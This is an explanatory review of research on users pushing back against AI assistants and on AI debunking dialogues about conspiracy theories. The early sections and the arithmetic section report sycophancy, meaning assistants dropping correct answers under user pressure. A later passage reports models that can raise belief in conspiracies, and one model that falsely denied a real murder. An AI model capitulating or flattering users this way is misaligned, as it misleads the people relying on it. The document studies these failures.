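# Does arguing back with an AI make users more or less accurate?

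## The question and the terms needed to answer it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that have learned from a large amount of text how to continue a conversation with a fitting reply. Users can doubt an assistant's answer, ask for a source or say that the answer is wrong. The assistant may then defend its answer, correct a real mistake or give way only because the user objected. Psychologists and computer scientists have each studied parts of this exchange, and their work bears on whether people come out of it with more accurate beliefs.

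Suppose a user asks whether Reno, Nevada, or Los Angeles is further west, and the assistant correctly answers Reno. The user objects that it must be Los Angeles, which is on the Pacific, while Reno is well inland. The objection sounds sensible, but the coast of California slants so far to the south-east that Reno is more than a degree of longitude further west. The assistant can keep its correct answer or switch to the wrong one. Now suppose the assistant first answers Los Angeles, and the user, who has just looked at a map, objects that it is Reno. In this case, switching would correct the error and keeping the first answer would preserve it.

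| | Assistant concedes | Assistant holds |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | The assistant's mistake is gone | The mistake stays, and the user may give up a true belief |
| User is wrong | A right answer is lost, and the user's error now has the assistant's backing | The right answer stays, and the user has a chance to learn it |

The user may sound equally sure in both rows, so an assistant that reacts only to how firmly people object can do better in one row only by doing worse in the other. An exchange is *truth-tracking* when its outcome depends on who is right and not on how firmly anyone insists.

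### Terms

*Belief accuracy* is how well a person's answers or stated confidence match what is true. It differs from how much a conversation changed their beliefs and from how satisfied they were with it. For example, Reno is farther west than Los Angeles. A user who goes from certain to fairly sure that Los Angeles is farther west has become more accurate, though their belief changed only a little. A user who switches from Reno to Los Angeles has become less accurate despite a larger change, and may still be satisfied with the conversation.

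*Pushback* is any user message that doubts, disputes or rejects the assistant's answer. This report divides it into two forms, following *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), a study of logged conversations between people and assistants. A *check* asks for evidence or confirmation without offering another answer, as in "What is your source?" A *challenge* says that the answer is wrong or offers a different one. Biswas and Lin count a message that does both, such as "That can't be right, are you sure?", as a challenge. The distinction matters because a challenge can give the assistant information to weigh, as in "It's Reno, I'm looking at the map", while a check such as "Are you sure?" does little more than prompt it to reconsider.

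A *concession* is any change of the assistant's answer towards the user's, whether or not the user is right. A *capitulation* is a concession in which the assistant drops a correct answer although the user gave no good reason to. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy, and it causes many capitulations.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a model's change of answer should be judged by the evidence available at the time, not by whether the new answer turned out to be correct. A user can offer good evidence for a wrong answer, or be right without offering any. On their account, factual sycophancy means giving a user's claim more weight than its evidence warrants, whether or not the user is right.

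*BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring sycophancy, shows how the two standards can lead to different judgments. It compares a model's stated probability with the one that Bayes' rule prescribes given the evidence. Sycophancy made the error larger when models had already moved too far in response to the evidence, but when they had moved too little, pressure from the user nearly always brought them closer to the right probability. *BASIL* treats that improvement as an accident, not as better reasoning. The arithmetic below counts outcomes because they determine the accuracy of a whole run of answers. Shapira and colleagues' standard is better for deciding whether an assistant behaved well in a single conversation.

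### Correcting the person and correcting the assistant

Whether arguing with an AI works is at least two questions, because either the user or the assistant may be wrong. When the user is wrong, the exchange helps only if it corrects the user. Researchers study this case in experiments on debunking dialogues, in which an assistant argues against a false belief that someone already holds. When the assistant is wrong, the exchange helps if the challenge corrects the assistant. Researchers study this case by testing how models respond to pushback, usually with a scripted challenge and no human participant.

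An assistant can keep the right answer through a long dispute and still leave the user as mistaken as before, partly because of how it phrases its disagreement. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how models respond to users' false assertions in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, and found that they tend to obscure their disagreement with affirmative or indirect wording. ("Pushback" in the title means the model's disagreement with the user, the reverse of its meaning here.) How a model structured and phrased its disagreement was related to how well it corrected people's beliefs. A test that scores only the assistant's final answer would not detect this relationship.

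When a user rightly objects that the answer is Reno and the assistant concedes, the assistant's answer improves, but the user already had the right answer. At most, the user gains confidence or avoids being talked out of a true belief. Anyone else who relies on the corrected answer gains more than the user who supplied it.

### Why arguing might help

The best-developed reason to think that arguing back could make users more accurate comes from psychology and predates chatbots. Mercier and Sperber's *Why do humans reason?* (2011) proposed that reasoning evolved mainly for argument. Listeners gain a great deal from what others tell them, but some speakers are mistaken or dishonest. Listeners therefore need "epistemic vigilance": they calibrate their trust in the speaker and check whether a claim fits what they already believe. If a listener does not trust a speaker enough, the speaker can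 still get a true claim across by giving reasons, which are premises that the listener accepts and from which the claim follows. On this view, reasoning is the ability to produce and judge such reasons.

The theory predicts that people who are arguing look for support for their own side and neglect the rest (confirmation bias), but that they judge other people's arguments fairly well, at least when they care about the answer. In a later review, Mercier (2016) concluded that the more the opinions in a discussion conflict, the more time people spend judging arguments rather than producing them, and the better the result. According to Mercier and Sperber, people give shallow arguments in many laboratory studies because the experimenter does not challenge them, so they have no reason to look for better ones. People who had to debate a topic gave better arguments for their views afterwards.

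Much of the evidence comes from a card puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the solver must choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, so the right choice is the cards showing a vowel and an odd number, but most people miss the odd number. In Moshman and Geil's 1998 experiment, about 9% of people solved the puzzle alone, against 70% in groups that discussed it. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) lists smaller gaps from later experiments, with 9% alone against 50% in groups for Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) and 20% against 63% for Mercier and colleagues (2016).

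Groups might do better because everyone follows the most confident member. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested this without groups. They gave 42 students in Paris three short math problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Each student then read one printed argument from an earlier participant, with no sign of how confident its writer had been. Students switched answers in 18 of 40 cases when they had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one, and in 0 of 35 cases when they had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one.

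A follow-up used a logic puzzle in which Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. The puzzle asks whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes whether or not Linda is married, but most people say nobody can tell because the puzzle doesn't say whether she is. This time the researchers also asked people how confident they were. Among those who began with the usual wrong answer, the more confident half were no less likely to change their minds. To check that people were not persuaded by the wording of the good argument alone, the researchers altered the puzzle so that the same argument no longer held. Of the 26 people who had the right answer to the altered puzzle, one was persuaded to change it.

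When Trouche and colleagues put students into groups of three to five with the original logic puzzle, the share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. Every group they analysed that had at least one right member ended up right, even when that member was not the most confident. Being able to talk also seems to matter. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) gave similar puzzles to 226 students in classes of about 19. Neighbours could discuss their answers in half the classes but only show them in the others. Right answers spread quickly with discussion, including in one class where two of 14 students had the right answer at the start. Merely seeing other people's answers did not speed up improvement.

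There are limits to what these results show. In these puzzles, anyone who follows the argument can see that it is correct. Reasoning can't settle the question about Reno and Los Angeles without a map, so a listener must eventually trust someone's evidence. The groups were also made up of equals who wanted the same thing. *Reasoning and Argumentation*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the condition for argument to help as common incentives combined with real disagreement, which a user and an assistant may or may not meet. Finally, a group usually needs at least one member who starts with the right answer. One of the discussion classes had no such member and stayed entirely wrong, although three of the small groups in the 2014 study found the answer without one.

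### Why it might hurt

If people follow arguments, they can be misled whenever the better-sounding argument supports the wrong answer. This already happens when people argue with each other. Massolo and colleagues had 239 Argentinian students judge whether short arguments were logically valid, either alone or in groups. Groups were better than individuals at recognising valid arguments (81% correct against 68%) but no better at rejecting invalid ones. When an invalid argument led to a believable conclusion, groups did worse, averaging 0.99 correct answers out of two against 1.22 for individuals. In discussion, the students seem to have found reasons for a conclusion they all already thought plausible.

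Trouche and colleagues report a similar exception. They gave ten-year-olds a problem about buying and reselling stamps. The right answer prevailed in only 8 of the 13 groups where someone had it, and confident members with wrong answers often won. They also discuss an older experiment in which talking made children's answers worse. The problem depended on a distinction in physics that the children had not learned, and the arguments for the wrong answer may have been quite sensible.

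A language model can argue fluently for almost any conclusion, on subjects where the user can't check the steps. Being good at judging arguments protects people least in that situation. The human experiments can't establish how large the danger is with AI, because none of them included a speaker with such fluency and broad knowledge.

Sycophancy creates a risk of too little argument rather than too much. Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts that when group members agree from the start, each finds further reasons for the shared view, nobody criticises those reasons, and the view hardens. A user whose assistant goes along with every objection is in much the same position, because the user has argued one side, as people do, and the assistant's reply adds reasons for that side.

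The obvious remedy is to train assistants to defer less to users, but Shapira and colleagues found that models which deferred less were also less likely to accept well-supported corrections.

### The arithmetic of a challenge

Some simple arithmetic shows when giving way does more good than harm. It is a simplified model made for this text, not a finding about any real assistant. Take questions with two possible answers, one of them right, and count only the cases in which the user challenges the assistant's answer. The user is then right exactly when the assistant is wrong. Let

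- *r* be the share of challenges in which the user is right,
- *a* be the assistant's concession rate when the user is right,
- *b* be its concession rate when the user is wrong.

Before the challenge the assistant is right in a share 1 − *r* of these cases. Each concession to a right user repairs an error, and there are *r*·*a* of those. Each concession to a wrong user destroys a right answer, and there are (1 − *r*)·*b* of those. So

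change in the assistant's accuracy = *r*·*a* − (1 − *r*)·*b*.

The same quantities give the chance that the user was right, once the assistant has conceded:

*r*·*a* / (*r*·*a* + (1 − *r*)·*b*).

Let the user be right in one challenge out of five, so that *r* = 0.2, and compare two assistants over 100 challenges.

| | *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.6 | *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers before the challenge | 80 | 80 |
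| Errors repaired (of 20) | 12 | 18 |
| Right answers lost (of 80) | 48 | 8 |
| Right answers afterwards | 44 | 90 |
| Chance that the user is right, given a concession | 20% | 69% |

The first assistant concedes equally often whether the user is right or wrong. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 44%. Its apologies feel like confirmation but are not evidence, because the user's chance of being right is 20% both before and after it concedes. The second assistant's accuracy rises to 90%. The user's chance of being right rises from 20% to 69% if it concedes and falls below 3% if it keeps its original answer.

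The two assistants differ in *correction selectivity*, the gap between *a* and *b*, which measures how much more readily an assistant accepts right corrections than wrong ones. A selective assistant can still become less accurate when challenged. At *r* = 0.2, wrong challenges outnumber right ones four to one, so accuracy rises only if *a* is more than four times *b*. An assistant with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.3 accepts right corrections three times as often as wrong ones, but its accuracy still falls by six percentage points.

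Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, published the same arithmetic as a "break-even rule" and tested it on small open models. In the notation used here, challenges help on balance when the assistant's accuracy before the challenge, 1 − *r*, is below *a*/(*a* + *b*). Lee uses *a* for the accuracy of the first answer, *c* for the *a* used here and *k* for the *b*. Under this rule, the more often an assistant's first answer is right, the more selective it must be about changing its answers to avoid losing accuracy on balance.

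The 2014 experiment with printed arguments gives human rates for comparison, with the student in the assistant's place. It found *a* = 18/40, or 0.45, and *b* = 0/35, or 0. If *b* is zero, challenges can only help. However, 35 cases are too few to rule out a true *b* of several per cent, and the students were reading reasons rather than bare contradiction.

The accuracy of the user's own beliefs depends on what the user does with the assistant's reply. In the example, a user who accepts the assistant's first answer without arguing is right 80% of the time. A user who argues and then adopts the assistant's final answer is right 44% of the time with the first assistant and 90% with the second. A user who argues and never changes their mind is right 20% of the time with either.

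The simplifications matter most for *r*. Real questions often have many possible answers, so user and assistant can both be wrong, and a concession may replace one error with another. People also don't challenge answers at random. An expert who objects only within their own field may be right in most challenges, and at *r* = 0.6 even the indiscriminate first assistant gains 12 points by conceding. An assistant that concedes easily can therefore serve a specialist tolerably but a beginner badly. Researchers can't measure *r* from logs of real conversations because, as Biswas and Lin point out, a transcript does not establish whether the user was right. Experimenters avoid this problem by using questions with known answers, but they then choose *r* themselves, so the average effect they find holds for the mix of right and wrong challenges they chose.

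## How far debunking dialogues moved beliefs, and what lasted

Before 2024, researchers had little evidence that any method could talk believers out of conspiracy theories. Many psychologists thought this was because the theories meet a need for control, certainty or uniqueness, so believers want them to be true and facts make little difference. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand proposed instead that earlier corrections had been too generic. A committed believer often knows more about the theory than the person arguing against it. Two believers may also hold the same theory for different reasons, so a ready-made rebuttal can fail to address what convinced either of them. A language model can respond to the specific points each believer raises.

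### The 2024 experiment

The paper, published in *Science* in September 2024, reports two main studies of American adults who answered online surveys for pay. In the first, which ran in January 2024, participants rated 15 well-known false conspiracy theories, then described in their own words a theory they found credible and the evidence that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, condensed the description into one sentence. Participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who had named a genuine conspiracy theory, rated it at least 50, and received an accurate summary.

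A random 60% of them then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo. The model's prompt included the person's theory, reasons and rating, and an instruction to "very effectively persuade" the person to drop the belief. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The conversations had three rounds of messages and took 8.4 minutes on average, and the model's replies were often hundreds of words long. The other 40% had the same kind of conversation about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. Everyone then rated the same sentence again.

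In this design, the model argues against whatever the participant believes, with no option to concede. Nearly all the beliefs were false, so a lower rating was nearly always a more accurate one. The experiment therefore covers only the case where the user is wrong and the assistant does not concede.

In the article's original figures, which predate a correction to the data, confidence fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than among the controls (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). Confidence dropped 21% from its starting level in the discussion group and 1% in the control group. The second study, of 2,286 people, used more neutral questions about conspiracy theories and disabled pasting so that participants couldn't paste in answers written by a chatbot. The difference between the groups was 12.3 points, with a drop of 19% in the discussion group and 3% in the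 control group. In a supplementary study with less attentive respondents, the difference was 11 points.

The "about 20%" drop that news reports quoted is a fifth of a person's starting confidence, not 20 points on the scale, so someone who began at 80 would typically end near 64. In the first study, 27% of those who argued with the model finished below the midpoint, against 2% of the controls. Most people became more accurate but still leaned towards their theory or finished exactly at the midpoint.

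Belief fell significantly for all but one of the twelve most common types of theory, including by 10.6 points for fraud in the 2020 presidential election and 11.8 for Covid-19. It fell further among people with more trust in AI and in institutions. It fell least, by 5.8 points, among people who rated the theory as extremely important to their view of the world. The confidence interval for that group runs from 0.3 to 11.4, so the true effect on them could be close to zero.

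To check whether the model told the truth, Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker to assess all 128 claims it made in example conversations from the 11 main topics. The checker rated 127 true, one misleading and none false, and found no political slant in any of them. This suggests the model rarely invented facts, although 128 claims are a small sample from thousands of conversations. It is weaker evidence of balance, because a model told to persuade can choose only the true facts that help its side.

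Although the study was not designed around such cases, 1.2% of the theories were unambiguously true, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of secret mind-control experiments. The model was also instructed to argue against these, but it did not lower belief in them. Confidence rose by 6.5 points relative to the controls, with a very large margin of error, and the result differed significantly from the one for false theories. A couple of dozen people are too few to settle much, but the result is what one would expect if evidence did the persuading, since the model had little to offer against a true claim. A model that misleads people might still weaken belief in true claims. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that such models could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it.

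### What remained after two months

The researchers asked participants in the first study to rate the same sentence again after 10 days and after two months. Their average confidence had barely changed since the end of the conversation. The estimated shift over two months was 0.03 points, with a confidence interval of about two points either way. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the difference from the controls would still have been 12.7 points.

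The lasting effect is stronger evidence that beliefs changed than the immediate one. Participants might report a lower belief rating right after the conversation to please the researchers or to be done with the chatbot, but they have less reason to do so two months later. Costello and colleagues explain the result with an older theory of persuasion, which holds that people keep a new opinion longer when they have thought through the arguments than when they have responded to the speaker's manner. The data fit that explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly.

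The conversations also affected beliefs that nobody had discussed. Average ratings of the 15 well-known theories fell by 3.1 points after a debunking dialogue and rose by 1.6 after a control conversation. Two months later they were still 2.5 points below their starting level. The change was larger for theories that a participant had believed at the outset: 9.4 points, against 3.3 for the controls. (The controls' own fall is probably a statistical effect. If one picks out the items that people rated highly, some of those ratings were high by chance and will come down the next time.)

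In the second study, people who had argued with the model said they were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promote their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believe it. They were not significantly less willing to join a protest supporting it, but few had been willing to begin with. These are stated intentions, and the study did not track what people did afterward.

### The errors in the data

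In June 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the article, a notice that warns readers of a possible problem while the journal looks into it. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had learned that their reporting contained inconsistencies and that some of their numbers were hard to reproduce from the public dataset. They investigated and found that the published analysis had not applied the screening criteria described in the manuscript, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the dataset. They gave *Science* a corrected analysis, built from the raw data, and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

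The notice came four months after the paper won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes the journal. Costello said none of the findings or conclusions would change, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In the same report, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said he and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College.

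On September 29, 2026, the researchers added corrected data to the article's public archive, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The corrected files hold 748 screened participants in the first study and 1,346 in the second. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The article had counted 774 in the first study and 2,190 in total, so the sample shrank by about 4%. The archive's summary still gives a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months, with effects on unrelated theories and on intentions. The detailed list of changes and the corrected results are in a separate archive, so the figures of 16.8 and 12.3 points are the original estimates and may shift slightly. As of early December 2026, *Science* does not appear to have published a correction to the article itself.

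The extra rows and loose screening are embarrassing in a prize-winning paper, but neither is a reason to think the effect isn't real. Although they could distort the size of a difference between two randomly assigned groups, they could not easily produce the same difference in new experiments with new participants.

### The same method on other beliefs

Several such experiments exist, though many of the same researchers ran them. One preregistered experiment focused on antisemitic conspiracy theories, which are old and often tied to a person's identity. In it, 1,224 American adults who endorsed such a theory either discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or took part in one of two control conditions. The debunking dialogue substantially reduced belief compared with the controls. People who started with an unfavourable view of Jews also viewed them more favourably afterwards.

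In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking with an AI could weaken the belief that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election. Before the 2024 election, they ran two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed some version of this claim. The AI tailored its information to the participant's claim, and in one version of the dialogue it also tailored its argument to the participant's values. Both versions lowered confidence in the claim more than an unrelated conversation or a bare statement that the claim was wrong. Appealing to values made no significant difference. Confidence fell most among participants who believed the claim most strongly, although they also had the most room to move.

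*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found in a further preregistered experiment, with 955 people, that the effect held even when participants thought the AI was human. This counts against the idea that people are persuaded only because they see a computer as neutral or all-knowing.

These beliefs had all been around for years, long enough for journalists and investigators to write the rebuttals that a model learns from. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied theories that were only days old. Their first experiment began three days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. The second began six days after the activist Charlie Kirk's murder in September 2025. The analyses covered people who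 suspected a conspiracy, 472 in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second. Half argued with a version of Google's Gemini for at least five rounds, a quarter read a list of 15 sourced facts, and a quarter debated cats and dogs.

| Fall in confidence in the participant's own theory (0–100 scale) | Trump, 2024 | Kirk, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Debunking dialogue compared with unrelated chat | 7.0 points | 7.5 points |
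| Debunking dialogue compared with fact list | 5.6 points | 6.5 points |

These falls are about half the size of those in the 2024 article. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit during the debunking dialogue, compared with three in the cats-and-dogs group and none among those who read the fact list. The researchers rightly counted everyone who quit as unmoved, but under the worst assumptions about who left, it is no longer clear that the dialogue worked better than the list.

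With few facts available about the Trump shooting, Gemini relied less on evidence than models had with older conspiracy theories. It relied more on the points that little was yet known and that an unanswered question does not prove a plot. A gain in accuracy is harder to define here, because a theory about a recent event may later prove true. Still, someone who is nearly certain of a plot that nobody has documented is too confident, given the evidence available at the time. The dialogue did not raise trust in the official account of the shooting, perhaps because no clear official account existed yet.

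In 34 conversations in the second experiment, the model generated the false claim that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because its training data ended before his death. An assistant instructed to argue against rumours can deny a real event as confidently as a false rumour. The researchers kept these conversations in the analysis, but excluding them made little difference to the immediate effects.

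The later surveys in this project covered new events rather than the original theory, so they measure whether the effect on suspicion carries over, not whether a particular correction lasts. Two months after the first experiment, police caught a second man who had apparently meant to shoot Trump. Among the 270 original believers who answered a survey about it, those who had been through the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of saying that the truth would be hidden from most people. The Kirk follow-up, which was preregistered and larger (872 people), found no such effect on beliefs about an attack on a church in Michigan. Participants who had been through the dialogue scored 3.3 points lower on a set of popular conspiracy theories, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up.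 The carry-over is therefore much less certain than the immediate effect.

### A month of judging headlines

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested whether debunking dialogues also teach people to tell whether other claims are true without the assistant's help. They recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain for three sessions, at weeks 0, 2 and 4. Of these, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, leaving 67.

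Participants judged news headlines with pictures. Some were real, such as a photograph of the wreckage of TWA Flight 800 in a hangar, and AI had generated the others. In each session participants first judged four items alone, two real and two fake. They then discussed the same four with GPT-4o, for up to nine rounds each, and judged them again. The model could search the web, and a version of the 2024 prompt instructed it to bring the user's belief into line with the truth. Finally, participants judged new items without help. Each session produced three scores: alone at the start, with the AI, and alone at the end.

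| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| With the AI, compared with alone on the same items | +21.3 points |
| Alone at the start of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points (not significant) |
| Alone at the end of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points |

Participants were more accurate while they had the model's help. Those who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and those who started with the right one kept it in 99%. Together with the 21-point gain, these rates imply that participants were right about three times in four on their own and well over nine times in ten after the conversation. But the model was nearly always right, because the researchers had tested it on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong. Participants hardly ever faced a fluent argument for a wrong answer, so the 99% doesn't show that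 they could have resisted one.

Performance at the start of each session is the fairest measure of lasting skill, because participants arrived rested and two weeks after their last conversation. After two sessions of practice, they did no better than at the beginning. Their performance fell by 6.8 points, with a confidence interval from −15.3 to +1.7. That range includes a real decline, no change and a very slight improvement, but it rules out the large gain in skill that people would want from a course on spotting fakes.

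The steeper drop at the end of sessions is more alarming and harder to interpret. It came almost entirely from fabricated items, on which accuracy fell by about 13 points with each session, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. A greater willingness to believe everything would not explain this pattern, because it should also have raised accuracy on real items. Rani and colleagues suggest that participants had come to rely on the model and had become less vigilant themselves.

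There are other possible explanations. By the last part of a 40-minute session, people had already had four long conversations, and by the third session they may have been bored as well as tired. The study used only 49 items across the three sessions, so the fakes in the last one may have been harder. Most importantly, as the researchers acknowledge, no comparison group did the same task for a month without AI. The evidence supports the claim that these dialogues taught no lasting skill, but it does not establish that they damaged people's existing skill.

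### Why the belief can last when the skill does not

A correction to one belief is easier to retain than a skill at judging claims, which a person has to apply to claims nobody has discussed with them. To retain the correction, they only need to remember a verdict and perhaps a reason or two, because the question is still the same two months later.

These dialogues mostly give people information specific to the case. One participant in the headline study thought that a real picture of voters in Kyrgyzstan was fake because the soldiers in it made the scene look staged. The model answered that the *New York Times* had reported the vote, that soldiers often guard elections in unstable countries, and that the building looked like a gymnasium, a common place for a polling station. The participant went from 60% sure that the picture was fake to completely sure that it was real. The correction worked,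 but almost nothing in it would help with the next picture. Later variants of the 2024 experiment traced its effect to this kind of relevant fact and evidence, so the case-specific content that makes a dialogue persuasive about one claim may also limit its use for others.

The model also ran the searches and weighed the results, so participants practised following its checks rather than doing their own. One remarked at the end of the month that "I was fairly passive in this process". The most useful general lesson in the conversations was to compare several sources. A participant who had been sceptical in the first week wrote in the last that "The AI taught me how to identify true information" by consulting many credible sources. But this lesson was of little use in the test, where participants had only a headline and a picture and, according to the model's own instructions, couldn't look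 anything up. A test that allowed searching might have found some learning that this one missed.

People's feeling that they have learned is a poor guide to whether they have. Rani and colleagues grouped participants by how their written comments changed over the month. The largest group, 27%, went from doubting the AI to crediting it with teaching them, but accuracy across the whole sample did not rise in that time.

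Participants in the 2024 article also lost some faith in theories they had not discussed, but this does not show that they gained a transferable skill, because all 15 of those theories were false. A person who becomes a little more doubtful of every conspiracy theory will look more accurate on such a list, but will also become more doubtful of real conspiracies such as MK Ultra. Similarly, someone who calls every headline fake will catch all the fakes but be right only half the time if half the headlines are real. A test can measure skill at telling true from false only if it contains both, as the headline study's did. The fall in general suspicion is real and probably useful to people who suspect too much, but it is a change of attitude that may not involve better judgment.

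No experiment has tracked both lasting corrections and skill in the same people. The 2024 study measured whether corrected beliefs lasted but did not test skill. The headline study showed participants two old items again in each later session but left them out of the accuracy analysis, so it does not report whether its corrections lasted. People were also more attached to the beliefs in the 2024 study, because they had held their conspiracy theories for years and had no attachment to a picture of a polling station. The conclusion that corrections last while skills do not is plausible, but it is inferred from two different experiments.

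Researchers in the headline study also compared 21 things the model did in conversation with how well people later spotted fakes. When the model asked guiding questions, such as which details the user could verify, accuracy tended to be slightly lower during the conversation and higher afterwards, when people were alone. When it gave the answer at the start, people tended to do worse on the fakes they judged before any help. With 21 comparisons, a few such patterns will appear by chance, and the model may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task. An experiment that assigned the questioning at random could test whether it teaches people more.

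## Whether the exchange matters or one message would do

A debunking dialogue gives people facts, a patient listener, a chance to object and a partner they may regard as neutral. Any of these might explain why their confidence in a conspiracy theory falls. If the facts account for most of the fall, an assistant could send one good message instead of arguing. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this by changing one feature of their 2024 dialogues at a time, in two experiments with a total of 2,193 American adults who had each named a conspiracy theory they believed.

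### Removing one ingredient at a time

The first experiment had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4. As in the original study, participants rated a one-sentence summary of their theory before and after three rounds of conversation. About a quarter had the standard dialogue, and the rest had one of seven variants.

| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in confidence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
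| Standard | 10.9 points | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 | 8.0 to 15.7 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 | 5.7 to 12.5 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
| Participant's own evidence left out of the rated sentence | 13.3 | 9.7 to 16.9 |
| Belief rated before participants explained their evidence | 10.3 | 6.8 to 13.8 |
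| No facts or reasoning | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |

Only the version without facts or reasoning was clearly weaker than the standard dialogue. The researchers told the model to persuade people without using counterevidence, logic or alternative explanations, although it could still say that the theory was false. The model used stories, comparisons and emotional appeals instead. It asked one person, who thought the US government had orchestrated the 9/11 attacks, to imagine the heartache of the victims' families, and that person's rating stayed at 60. Conversations in this version averaged fewer than one specific, checkable claim, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Length does not explain the difference, because the model wrote more words here than in the version with short replies, which worked at least as well as the standard one.

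The AI's verdict alone hardly moved people, which suggests they weren't simply deferring to it. Trust still makes some difference. When Costello and colleagues pooled their second experiment with the two from 2024, the dialogue lowered confidence by about 17 points among people with fairly high trust in AI and by 11 points, still a large drop, among those with fairly low trust.

The version in which the model only informed people is the closest to ordinary use, since everyday assistants aren't instructed to talk users out of a belief, and it worked about as well as the standard version. The two changes to the rating procedure addressed a different concern, that people might lower their rating of a sentence because it mentioned one piece of evidence they now accepted was bad, while believing the theory as firmly as before. Confidence fell just as far when the sentence left that evidence out.

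"About as well" is a loose claim because each variant had only 127 to 164 participants. The comparisons had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of six or seven points, which is more than half of the standard effect. If calling the conversation a debate had weakened the effect by a third, the experiment could easily have missed it. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers estimated that each of the six other variants had at least a 97% probability of keeping at least half of the standard effect. So neither the AI's apparent neutrality nor the friendly framing is likely to produce most of the effect, but either could still contribute.

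The experiment also can't separate the effects of facts from those of reasoning, because the researchers removed both together, along with references to sources. When they analyzed the transcripts, they found that confidence fell further when the model's first message relied more on rebuttal and evidence, or on sources and experts. Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy had no clear relationship with the outcome. These findings are correlations, and the model may have had more evidence to offer against weaker theories.

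### One message against three rounds

The second experiment tested whether the exchange itself matters, using 903 participants and GPT-5.2, a much later OpenAI model. One group had the standard three-round dialogue. Another read a *static message*, a text that the reader cannot answer. The model wrote this message for each participant under the same instructions as in the dialogue, except that it was told not to end with a question. A third group had a conversation on the same unrelated topics as the 2024 controls.

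| | Dialogue | Single message | Unrelated conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 336 | 364 | 203 |
| Average fall in confidence | 14.6 points | 11.8 points | 1.4 points |
| Moved from above the midpoint to below it | 23% | 17% | 2% |
| Factual claims from the model, on average | 44 | 19 | not counted |
| Left before the final rating | 5.1% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

Excluding the 1.4 points that people moved anyway, the dialogue moved them 13.2 points and the single message moved them 10.4, or 79% as much. The 95% interval around this estimate runs from 58% to 101%, so the back-and-forth could account for anywhere from none of the dialogue's effect to about two fifths of it.

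The experiment was too small to measure the difference between the dialogue and the message precisely. It had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 4.6 points but found a gap of only 2.8, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Costello and colleagues estimate a 97% probability that the dialogue works better, but only a 7% probability that it does so by more than five points. The best guess is therefore that the dialogue helps slightly more than the message. Some of that advantage may come from differences in who stayed, since more people left during the dialogue. Counting everyone who left as unmoved shrinks the gap to about 2.2 points.

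Even if the gap is real, it may not come from the chance to reply. People in the dialogue also read more than twice as many factual claims and spent longer on the subject. The number of claims may not matter much, though, since halving the length of the replies in the first experiment cut claims by a third without any visible loss. A direct test would give one group a single message with as many facts as a full conversation.

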